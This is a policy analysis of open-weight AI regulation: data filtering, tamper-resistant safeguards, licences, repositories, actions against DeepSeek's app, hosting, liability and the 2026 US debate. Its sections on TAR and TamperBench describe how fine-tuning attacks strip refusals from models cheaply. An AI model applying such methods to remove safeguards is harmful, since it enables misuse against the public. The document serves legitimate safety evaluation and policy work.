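The most discouraging result comes from specialised biology models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences that excluded viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at tasks involving viral proteins and about as good as before at most others. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost ability, and this cost less than $80 for the largest model (3 billion parameters).

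Reversing the filtering took so few resources partly because most of the missing sequences are public. Larger models required more, so filtering might become a serious obstacle in much larger models, but nobody has shown this. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that governments may also need to control access to the models or to the most sensitive data. They found some support for data controls, since models trained on some families of viruses mostly did not become good at others.

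Another approach is to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the network during training and delete that part before release. A developer could then publish the reduced model and offer the full one to vetted researchers. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering doesn't help a developer who has already trained a model, which is one reason researchers keep trying to protect finished models. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced a method called TAR, which starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. The training software repeatedly simulates an attack on the model, then adjusts the pre-attack weights so that similar attacks will work less well. The adjustments are also meant to keep the model's behaviour on harmless text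 unchanged.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, including some they added after those attacks had broken earlier versions. They reported that it withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning and did far better than 12 other safeguards at a similar level of general ability. This claim was important because some researchers at the time thought the problem was unsolvable.

Outside tests were less favourable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences, against the same nine attacks. For each attack, the researchers searched for the settings that most weakened the safeguards without making the model much less capable. They scored answers from 0 to 1 according to how fully and convincingly the model complied with harmful requests. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

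TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model unprotected, but it also made the model much less capable. Before any attack, the model scored about 18% with TAR and 45% without it on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. They tested only safeguards that make a model refuse, so their results do not contradict the findings on filtering.

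The survey by Casper and colleagues, first released in October 2025, found that inventors of defences often reported that their methods withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful fine-tuning examples. When other researchers attacked these defences, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations accept that these methods can weaken a model or fail under attack, but argue that it is "far too early to dismiss their efficacy". That is a good reason to fund more research, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights this year should still assume that a safeguard added after pretraining will fail.

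### How to judge a claim that a safeguard lasts

A developer's claim that its safeguard withstands 5,000 steps of fine-tuning means little by itself, because a step can be any size. Each step in the protein study, for example, used eight times as many tokens as a step in Deep Ignorance. A regulator should ask how much text the fine-tuning used in total, how much it cost, and how large it was relative to the original training.

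| Model and safeguard | Later training | Share of original training | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance, 6.9 billion parameters, filtering | About 300 million tokens | 0.06% | $50 |
| DETER, 1 billion parameters, filtering alone | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005% | Less than a cent |
| DETER, 1 billion parameters, filtering and suppression | 2.09 million tokens | 0.01% | 4 cents |
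| Protein model, 3 billion parameters, filtering | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | 0.4% | $47–79 |

Maiwald and colleagues estimated the costs for Deep Ignorance and the protein model. The DETER costs are rough calculations based on that team's assumptions about chip speed and rental prices. The rows also use different measures of success. The DETER models only had to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, while the Deep Ignorance models had to answer expert questions. DETER is therefore not necessarily a weaker safeguard.

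Computing is cheap in every row. If 300 million tokens were also enough for a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, computing would cost about $2,500, although a larger model might need more text. Expertise and data could cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the question sets and documents behind their experiment cost more than $200,000 to create, and they estimate that an attacker might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars on good training text. A claim about a safeguard should therefore state whether the attacker already had the data.

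The regulator should also ask which kinds of modification the developer tried. Most studies concentrate on fine-tuning, and a safeguard that resists one kind of change can fail against another. It is just as important to ask how strong the attacks were, because a developer could truthfully report only the results of a weak one. One defence that Hossain and colleagues tuned for a Qwen model cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weak attack. Under a strong attack, every defence they tuned in this way still left a score of at least 0.82.

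Who tests a safeguard also matters. Its inventors know it best, but they have less reason than a rival to keep looking for ways to defeat it. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models, then published the models so that others could try. A commercial developer could give outside testers the weights before release and let them choose the attacks.

Finally, the developer should report how the model's useful abilities changed, both after adding the safeguard and after the attack. TAR shows why the first measurement is necessary. The second prevents false alarms, because an attack that removes a model's refusals can also ruin the model. In one unrestricted test, a Qwen model's general ability score fell from 59% to 18%. It complied with harmful requests, but its answers would probably have been of little use.

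### Why biology is easier than hacking

Filtering works best when a dangerous ability depends on specialised facts that appear in a small share of the training data, as with some biological risks. A model can explain photosynthesis or help a student with genetics without detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more infectious. But removing that knowledge also makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers, and the protein study shows that public data can make filtering easy to reverse.

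According to Casper and colleagues, filtering has worked for whole scientific or engineering fields but not for some narrower topics. They add that OpenAI found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish enough detail to explain why some filters work and others do not.

Hacking is different because it mostly requires the same skills as legitimate programming and security work. A programmer who repairs a security flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it, and a tool that finds flaws for defenders will also find them for attackers. A developer could remove manuals for malicious software from the training data, but the model would still learn to read code, plan a long task and recover from mistakes. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss's hacking results mostly reflected its general competence. A filter broad enough to remove that competence would ruin the model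 as a programming assistant. Casper and colleagues treat filtering for cybersecurity as an open question, but it looks much less promising than filtering for biology.

Filtering training data works poorly against fraud, since writing a convincing message to a bank customer takes only ordinary writing skill. It also works poorly against general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because such behaviour does not depend on precise facts that a developer can leave out. In some experiments, removing toxic text made models easier to trick, possibly because they had learned less about what to avoid.

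### What a regulator could reasonably require

A regulator could start by asking developers of the most capable open-weight models which subjects they filtered, how much text they removed and how they checked the result. Several large developers said publicly in 2025 that they filtered harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details. Developers would not need to reveal their search terms or the removed documents, which could help an attacker.

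For biological risks, the regulator could go further and require developers to filter their training data or explain why they did not. The computing cost is low enough that expense alone is a poor excuse, though building a good filter also takes expert time. The regulator would have to make the request before pretraining. In the EU, the AI Office could do this when a developer gives advance notice of a model with systemic risk. Developers of models for medical research need an alternative, such as offering the unfiltered version only to approved users on the developer's own servers.

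A developer that relies on a safeguard to justify publishing a model should have to test the safeguard by modifying the model, then report the methods, the budget, who did the testing and which abilities the model lost. A small company whose model is far from any danger threshold should be exempt. Such testing is not yet normal practice. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that leading developers of open-weight models rigorously tested them with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release. TamperBench's software is public, so developers do not have to design every test themselves.

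The regulator should not demand a safeguard that nobody can remove. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so such a rule would amount to a ban on publishing weights. The EU's code of practice more realistically asks for a level of resistance that depends on how the developer releases the model. The AI Office could make this easier to check by specifying how much money, data and expertise an attacker is assumed to have, and updating those amounts as computing gets cheaper. Passing the test would show only that the safeguard withstood an attacker with those resources. Tse and colleagues accordingly advise developers to allow for more uncertainty in their risk estimates for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

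No current safeguard inside the weights would justify publishing a model with dangerous hacking skills. A regulator should therefore judge such a model with its refusals removed but its abilities intact.

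## Enforcing country rules after release

A government cannot control every copy of a model once its weights are public, but it can still give orders to the people and companies that distribute, run, build on or misuse the model.

| Where a country can act | What it can order | Who usually complies | How people evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The developer must add or drop certain terms | Companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect | They ignore the terms |
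| Repository | Remove a model, check visitors' ages, act on complaints | Large, well-known repositories | They upload the model elsewhere or hide their location |
| Cloud host | Identify customers, stop offering a model | Domestic hosts and the big international ones | They rent machines abroad or buy their own |
| App or website | Stop collecting data, label output, stop serving the country | Services that want to stay in the market | They keep the installed app or use the website |
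| Business user | Stop a use, correct a fault, keep records | Most established firms | They hide which model is inside the product |
| Public buyer | Refuse a product or set conditions in the contract | Agencies and their main suppliers | A supplier renames the model, or staff use their own phones |
| Person who causes harm | Pay damages or a fine, or go to prison | People the police can identify and reach | They stay anonymous or act from abroad |

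Commentators disagree about which of these to rely on. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act, and that governments should abandon export controls that do not work. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Both approaches require a government to find a company that it can reach and that others cannot easily do without.

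### Licences that leave out whole countries

A developer can exclude people in certain places from a licence. Meta has done this for its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the licence from individuals who live in the EU and from companies whose main place of business is there. Meta announced the exclusion in 2024 and blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. Meta was willing to release the models in Britain, which has similar data protection law.

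Meta also asked for a technical barrier. Durner, in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, recorded that the Hugging Face pages for the Llama 3.2 multimodal models blocked downloads from the EU. Meta repeated the EU clause in its policy for Llama 3.3, which confused some users because that model handles only text. When ptrdvn asked about the clause in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, Meta's staff confirmed that the model was text-only.

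Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* sets out large gaps in the exclusion, which restricts European developers but still lets the model reach European consumers. An engineer in Lyon may use the model in her work for an employer based in Boston, but not for a project of her own. The Boston company may sell a product built on the model to customers in Lyon, but a French competitor is not allowed to build the same product.

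Tencent (2025) included a stricter clause in the licence for its image generator, Hunyuan Image 3.0. The clause excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and it covers the model's output as well as the model. An illustrator in Canada could not let a French magazine print a picture made with it. Tencent gives no reason in the licence for choosing those three places.

Both companies have since released models without such a clause, though their older models remain restricted. In July, Tencent (2026) released its large language model Hy3 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, for developers "worldwide". On the model's Hugging Face page, a user from the EU thanked Tencent for listening to feedback and removing the block. In August, Meta released a small multimodal model, Muse Glimmer, under the same licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

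A company may lawfully exclude a country, since it does not have to offer its products everywhere. Under the AI Act, if a provider clearly excludes the EU, its duties can also shift to a firm that sells a product there containing the model. Tencent's exclusion is clearly worded, but it may not be enough if people in the EU can still download the files.

Meta restricted the use of Llama 4 in the EU, but in its guidance it invites foreign companies to sell products containing the model there. A regulator could reasonably conclude that Meta has not clearly excluded the EU and is still the provider. The question is not yet urgent for Llama 4, which was released in April 2025, because providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

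Tencent's clause is closer to compliance, provided that Tencent also blocks downloads, because it is meant to keep the model and its effects out of places whose rules Tencent does not want to follow. Meta's clause is mostly avoidance. It leaves Europeans exposed to the model's faults through foreign products but unable to study or adapt the model themselves. Either kind of territorial clause also defeats the purpose of the 2025 Paris Statement, whose signatories wanted open models and compliance in the same country.

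The two companies dropped their clauses as the EU was getting stricter. Hy3 came out a month before the Commission gained the power to impose fines, and Muse Glimmer came out a week after it did. European law evidently did not make the exclusions necessary. Competition for developers is a more likely reason for the change than new confidence about the legal risks, though neither company has explained its decision.

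### Licences that forbid a use

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. They designed it to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Reuters could not confirm how well it worked, and the research paper behind the story did not show that the army had put it into service. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy.

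Meta could do little else. A developer can end a user's licence for breaking its terms, and Tencent's licence, which also bans military use, then requires the user to delete the model. But the developer would have to find the user and persuade a court with jurisdiction over them to act. Tencent's licence requires all disputes to be resolved in Hong Kong. A Chinese military institute is unlikely to obey a Californian court, and a government that objects to the use can't enforce the licence on the developer's behalf.

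Licence terms have more effect on companies that want to obey them. Under Meta's guidance, an electricity company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid, even if the company is officially certified to run critical infrastructure. A careful utility will choose another model, although the law may allow the use. The same ban is unlikely to deter a criminal, so regulators assessing the risk of a release should give the developer little credit for a list of forbidden uses.

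### Repositories, and Civitai's exit from Britain

Rules are easier to enforce through a repository than through a licence because a repository has an address and an owner, and can remove files. In the EU, the Digital Services Act covers companies that store content for their users, which should include model repositories. Under Article 16, anyone can send such a company a notice alleging that it stores illegal content. The company must consider the notice but does not have to remove the item, though it can become liable if it knows of illegal content and leaves it up. Under Article 9, a national authority with the necessary powers can order the company to act against illegal content.

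The difficult step is showing that a set of weights is illegal. In many countries, a small model tuned to produce sexual images of children is clearly illegal. A general model is not illegal just because someone could modify it to produce such images. Under the Digital Services Act's broad definition of illegal content, an authority might argue that a model is illegal if its developer ignored the AI Act, but nobody seems to have tested this argument against a model repository.

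Britain's Online Safety Act requires sites to assess and reduce risks even if no one has complained. Sites that allow pornography have had to check visitors' ages since 25 July 2025. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and can ask a court to cut a site off from payment services or British internet providers.

Civitai is an American site where people share image models, including thousands of small modifications that add a style, a character or a sexual act to a general model. Visitors can also generate images on the site. In July 2025 the company announced that it would block visitors from the United Kingdom, and the block began the night before age checks became mandatory there. Civitai said its small team could not bear the cost of complying or the legal risk of making a mistake.

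The block achieved part of what Parliament wanted, because British teenagers can no longer reach the site by accident. It did not remove any models, so people outside Britain can still use them to make sexual images of people who live there. People in Britain can get around the block with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country, and VPN apps rose to the top of Britain's download charts in the days after the age checks began. British artists with no interest in pornography also lost access to the site.

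Removing models for everyone is more effective, but the files tend to reappear. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. By July, 404 Media reported, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. A useful order would therefore require a repository to look for further copies as well as remove the one in the complaint. Software can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, but changing a single weight gives the file a different hash. To find altered copies, staff have to examine names, descriptions and sample images, which uploaders can disguise.

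### Three actions against DeepSeek's app

In 2025, authorities in Italy, South Korea and Germany took action against DeepSeek's chatbot, mainly over how it handled users' personal data. None acted against the model's weights, which stayed on Hugging Face throughout.

Italy was the first country to act, when its data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January what it did with Italians' data. CPO Magazine's *Deepseek Disappears From App Stores in Italy as Data Protection Authority Investigates* reports that the app left the Italian app stores the next day, apparently because DeepSeek withdrew it. The company then told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) records that the regulator found this reply entirely unsatisfactory and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing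 Italian users' data. In a legal commentary, Romano writes that the order was based on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, and was issued because DeepSeek's privacy policy did not comply with the regulation.

DeepSeek only partly obeyed the order. Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, found that people who already had the app could keep using it and that the website still worked. According to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, the order lasts until DeepSeek has clarified and fixed the problems, so it presumably still applies. DeepSeek has since been more cooperative with Italy's competition authority. In January 2026, after DeepSeek made binding commitments, the authority closed a case about missing warnings that the chatbot can invent facts.

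South Korea got further with only a recommendation. Its Personal Information Protection Commission advised DeepSeek to suspend the service, and the company stopped new downloads on 15 February 2025. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had not taken some of the country's data protection rules into account (Reuters, *New downloads of DeepSeek suspended in South Korea, data protection agency says*, 2025). Investigators had found that the app was quietly sending data to servers of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok (IAPP, *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*).

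The commission published its findings in April. DeepSeek had not let users opt out of having their conversations used for AI development, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*. It had also lacked protections for children under 14. The commission asked the company to find a legal basis for sending data abroad and to delete the prompts it had already transferred (*DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, Korea JoongAng Daily, 2025). It also recommended that DeepSeek appoint a representative in Korea.

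DeepSeek could decide when to return to the Korean market, and its app has been available there again since 28 April, with a revised privacy policy and a Korean version of it. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says the company accepted the recommendations in part. The commission promised to keep monitoring the app.

On 6 May 2025, the Berlin data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending users' data to China, meet the legal conditions for sending it, or withdraw the app. DeepSeek did none of these. Her office chose not to impose a fine, which would have been hard to collect in China (The Edge Singapore). On 27 June it instead notified Apple and Google under Article 16 that the app was illegal content (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

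Both companies refused to remove the app. The annual report of the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, *Jahresbericht 2025*, lists the office's next steps as an internal complaint to the two app stores and then, possibly, an out-of-court dispute procedure. The app was still available to Germans at the end of 2025.

The law professor Theodore Christakis considers the German approach mistaken, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*. He objects that a notice leaves Apple and Google to judge a complicated privacy dispute, whereas a binding order under Article 9 could be appealed in court. He also argues that an app which collects data directly from its users does not "transfer" it under the GDPR. The Berlin office may have an answer to the second point, because it complains that DeepSeek passes the data to other Chinese companies for processing. His first objection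 is stronger, and the outcome supports it. If an authority is sure that an app breaks the law, it should seek an order that the app stores have to obey.

The Korean recommendation achieved more than the Italian order, although only the order was binding. Three cases are too few to explain why. DeepSeek may have cared more about the Korean market, or the Korean commission may have offered it an easier way to return.

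It was reasonable for the authorities in all three countries to leave the weights alone, because they objected to the transfer of users' data to China. A German company that runs DeepSeek's model on its own machines sends no data there, so in this respect the downloaded model is a lawful alternative to the unlawful app. Acting against the app would not fix a fault in the model itself, such as the insecure code that CrowdStrike got from DeepSeek-R1, because every downloaded copy would have the same fault.

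South Korea has a tougher remedy, which is to order the deletion of a model. The commission did this in a case about the payment company Kakao Pay because of an illegal transfer of data to China. A company can fully comply with such an order only if it has never published the weights.

### Cloud hosts and the size of the model

How well a country can enforce its rules through cloud hosts depends on how many people need a host to run a model, which depends largely on how much memory the model needs. To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit in the machine's fast memory, so the minimum memory needed is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers usually publish weights at one or two bytes per parameter. Users can compress them further, to about half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality.

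| Model | Parameters | Two bytes each | One byte each | Half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| Hy3 | 299 billion | 598 GB | 299 GB | 150 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

The Hy3 figures match the file sizes on Hugging Face that Willison (2026) reports in *tencent/Hy3*, 598 GB in full and 300 GB compressed. Hy3 uses only 21 billion parameters for each token, which makes it faster but does not much reduce the memory it needs, since the next token may use different parameters.

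A laptop with 32 GB of memory can hold the compressed Muse Glimmer, so people can run it without a hosting company. At one byte per parameter, Hy3 needs at least four data-centre chips with 80 GB each. Kimi K3 needs at least 18 of these chips even after heavy compression, and more for long conversations. Few people own such equipment, so most K3 users must use a hosting company, which a government can identify, inspect and fine.

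That company's control over how the model is used depends on what it sells. If it offers the model ready to use, it has much the same control as the developer of a hosted model. If it only rents out machines, it knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but usually not which model they run or what they ask it. A government can therefore order the first kind of company to stop offering a particular model, and require the second kind to check customers' identities and cooperate with the police.

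Several things weaken this control. A customer can rent machines in a country that does not vet customers. Hardware is improving, and Meta says even Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers. Developers also distil large models into small ones, as Meta did to make Muse Glimmer. A small model rarely inherits all of the large model's abilities, but if it inherits a dangerous one, controlling the large model's hosts no longer contains that ability. A government can therefore use hosts to slow the spread of an ability for a while, and should use the time to prepare for small models that have it.

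### Business users, public buyers and offenders

A business that builds an open-weight model into its product is often the easiest party to regulate after release, because it has customers in the country and can change its own copy of the model. A data protection authority can order it to stop processing data, and a medicines regulator can make it correct a health app, regardless of who trained the model. In its guidance, Meta refers users with privacy questions to the firm that built the product, since Meta cannot know how that firm handles their data.

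The main obstacle is that regulators may not know which model a product contains. A firm may put its own brand name on a modified Chinese or American model, and its customers would not notice. Regulators could require firms in sensitive fields to record the model's name, version and source, and what they changed. Regulators would need these records to find the affected products when someone discovers a fault in the original model.

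Governments can also restrict what they buy and use themselves. By February 2025, Taiwan and Australia had banned DeepSeek's app from government devices, and New York, North Carolina, Texas and Virginia had banned DeepSeek from state-owned ones, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*. Purchasing rules are quick to adopt and apply to people the government already manages. Some American politicians want to extend such bans to private hosting and use.

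A government that bans an app still has to decide what its agencies may do with the model's weights. A ministry that ran DeepSeek's model on its own isolated servers would avoid the risk of data going to China, but not the risk of biased answers or faulty code. A purchasing rule should therefore name the risk it addresses. Suppliers could otherwise appear to comply with a ban by relabeling the model, so the contract can require them to disclose which model they use, accept tests, and pay for a replacement if they give false information.

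Criminal law applies to offenders whichever model they use, so someone who commits fraud with a model run at home can still be prosecuted. A seized computer may hold the weights, prompts and results. But the police must first find the offender without a host's logs, and the offender may be in a country that will not cooperate. Prosecution works better for crimes that leave a victim, a payment or a published image to trace. It protects poorly against a catastrophe because punishment comes only after the harm.

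### Reporting, correcting and withdrawing a model

A developer that cannot see how people use its model depends on outside reports. In its Llama 4 policy, Meta asks people to report violations and software bugs, which is a sensible minimum.

A useful report would identify the exact version by its hash and include any modifications, the settings, the prompt and the answer. If the copy is unmodified, the developer or outside experts can run the same files and try to reproduce the fault. If the fault appears only in a modified version, the developer can tell the regulator and pass the report to the modifier.

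The developer can persuade people to install a corrected version by posting a warning on every page where it offers the model and writing to the hosts and companies it knows about. Those hosts may serve a large share of users, so a developer should keep a list of them from the day of release. Some firms that have fine-tuned the faulty version will decide that the fault is not serious enough to justify fine-tuning the corrected one.

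Meta has withdrawn the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 from its download page and directs people to Llama 3.3, which it calls a high-performance replacement. This was ordinary product management, not a response to a danger, but a developer could steer new users away from a faulty model in the same way.

The European Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model with serious systemic risks, but the order would have to list steps that the provider can take. It could require the provider to take down its own files, ask repositories to remove copies, end its agreements with hosts, publish a warning and report on the results after a month. A provider could not carry out a general order to "recall the model", so it would have to either admit failure or falsely claim success. The Commission could also send separate requests to the large repositories and hosts, which would probably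 have more effect than anything the provider did alone.

### Who pays for the harm

Suppose a Spanish company fine-tunes an American developer's open-weight model and sells it as an app for managing medicines. A clinic in Seville recommends the app to a patient. The app tells the patient to take ten times the correct dose, and the patient ends up in hospital.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Under the directive, the patient would have to prove that the app was defective and caused the injury, but not that the Spanish company was careless. A court can presume the defect if the company withholds evidence, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

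The American developer could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component, if the fault was in the original weights. It could defend itself by showing that the model was sound when released and that the fine-tuning introduced the error. The parties can test this by giving the original and the modified weights the same question. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside a commercial activity. That protects a volunteer or a university, but it is less clear whether it protects a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its cloud service.

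If a third firm had substantially modified the app after the Spanish company sold it, that firm would be liable as the manufacturer of the modified version. The clinic's liability depends on Spanish negligence law. The clinic would risk liability if its staff had ignored a warning or used the app for a purpose its maker had ruled out, but not merely because it trusted an approved product.

Developers try to pass these costs on to users. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan Image disclaims all liability as far as the law allows and requires the user to cover any claims others bring against Tencent. Such a clause may determine whether Tencent or a company that accepted the licence ultimately pays. It cannot bind an injured patient who never saw it, and under the Directive a manufacturer cannot contract out of its liability to injured people.

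The patient will usually sue the company that sold the finished product, since it is the easiest to find. That is a fair starting point, because the company chose the model and profited from it. But the company should be able to recover the money from a developer that hid a known fault. Otherwise, the developer would have little financial reason to publish its test results, and small firms would carry risks they cannot assess.

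Liability is harder to establish for deliberate misuse. If a fraudster removes a model's safeguards and uses it to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner cannot claim under the Directive, which covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data but not purely financial loss. The Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so the pensioner would have to rely on national law and show that the developer was careless in publishing the model. In the United States, it is also unclear whether weights that a company gives away free count as a product.

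A court should not hold a developer responsible for every fraud committed with its model, any more than it would blame a printer maker for forged invoices. The case for liability is stronger if the developer published the weights after its own tests had shown that the model could carry out a serious attack once someone removed its refusals. Even a large award might leave most victims unpaid, because the developer could be a small company or based in a country whose courts do not enforce foreign judgments.

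## Deciding whether to restrict open release

Orders to hosts, app makers and business users reach many of the people who run a model, but probably not the ones a government fears most. If a model could help someone attack a power grid or make a virus, the best time to act is before the developer publishes the weights. Throughout the second half of 2026, Americans argued about whether their government should restrict open-weight models. The argument was often confusing because it combined the question of whether some models are too dangerous for anyone to publish with the question of whether American companies should use Chinese ones.

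### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

Some American officials had wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models since 2025. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which limits what Americans may export without a licence to listed companies. Officials also discussed a security advisory, supply-chain rules and an executive order that would have made American hosts liable for security breaches. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation stopped all these plans, but some of those colleagues had left by the summer of 2026.

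On 16 July Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost much less than comparable American models. Within about a week, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, or training K3 on its answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese companies that did this covertly and on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The Commerce Department was also investigating whether Chinese companies had obtained advanced American chips. An official described the talks about adding Moonshot to the Entity List as preliminary (Schwartz, in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*).

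Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models. China's commerce ministry also rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

The claim about Fable 5 is doubtful. Because of the June export directive, customers had been able to use the model for only about 18 days when K3 came out. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, concluded that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". Moonshot could still have learned from older American models.

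### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 32 signatories on the first day, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). The final list has more than 250, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and Amazon. The signatories asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because nobody can reliably trace or reverse modified versions.

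The letter does not mention China, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out. Its signatories therefore did not have to say whether they would accept a ban on Chinese models alone.

OpenAI's signature surprised some people. Around the same time, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted a "coherent national framework" for evaluating new models and managing their risks, and that Chinese advances were not an argument against openness. A company can oppose a ban and still support scrutiny, but OpenAI had not explained how its framework would treat a model that failed an evaluation. Xinhua lists OpenAI among the first signatories, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports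 that OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend after first abstaining.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on the company's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the criminals or terrorists who would misuse them.

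Amodei mainly feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression. A government could do this whether or not it published the weights. He proposed stricter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

### From the summer to the December appeal

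The administration had not listed or sanctioned Moonshot by the autumn. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). By mid-October, Zhou saw a policy emerging from purchasing limits, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors (*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

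On 18 November, Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) described a milder idea, under which companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent, would have to disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites. Officials hoped this would discourage companies from using the models while avoiding a new restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb said it used only a limited number of Chinese models, all through approved American service providers.

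Two days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a report on a seven-month investigation. The committees compared Chinese models to the Huawei equipment that American carriers had to remove from their networks, and argued that a renamed and modified model is even harder to trace than equipment. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees' 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

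The committees also had a newer argument about misuse, based on breaches at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. Public reports said the attacker had used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. This is more serious evidence than a benchmark score. But DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service, so the breaches alone do not show how much publishing the weights contributed.

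On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Its chief executive had made the same argument in August, writing that the group's members build with both open and proprietary models and that their customers want to choose (Espinel, 2026).

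### Does openness make AI more secure?

The July letter's best argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so cyber defenders need models of comparable ability that they can examine and adapt. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM 5.2 against an intruder. The letter also says that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that many independent researchers can find faults in a public model, as they do in open-source software.

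The comparison with software is weaker for repairs. If volunteers fix a security hole in a web server, honest owners install the fix and attackers lose a way in. But someone who wants to misuse a language model chooses which version to run, and will keep the one whose safeguards are easiest to remove. Public scrutiny is still useful for faults that harm the user, such as insecure code, because the user wants the corrected version.

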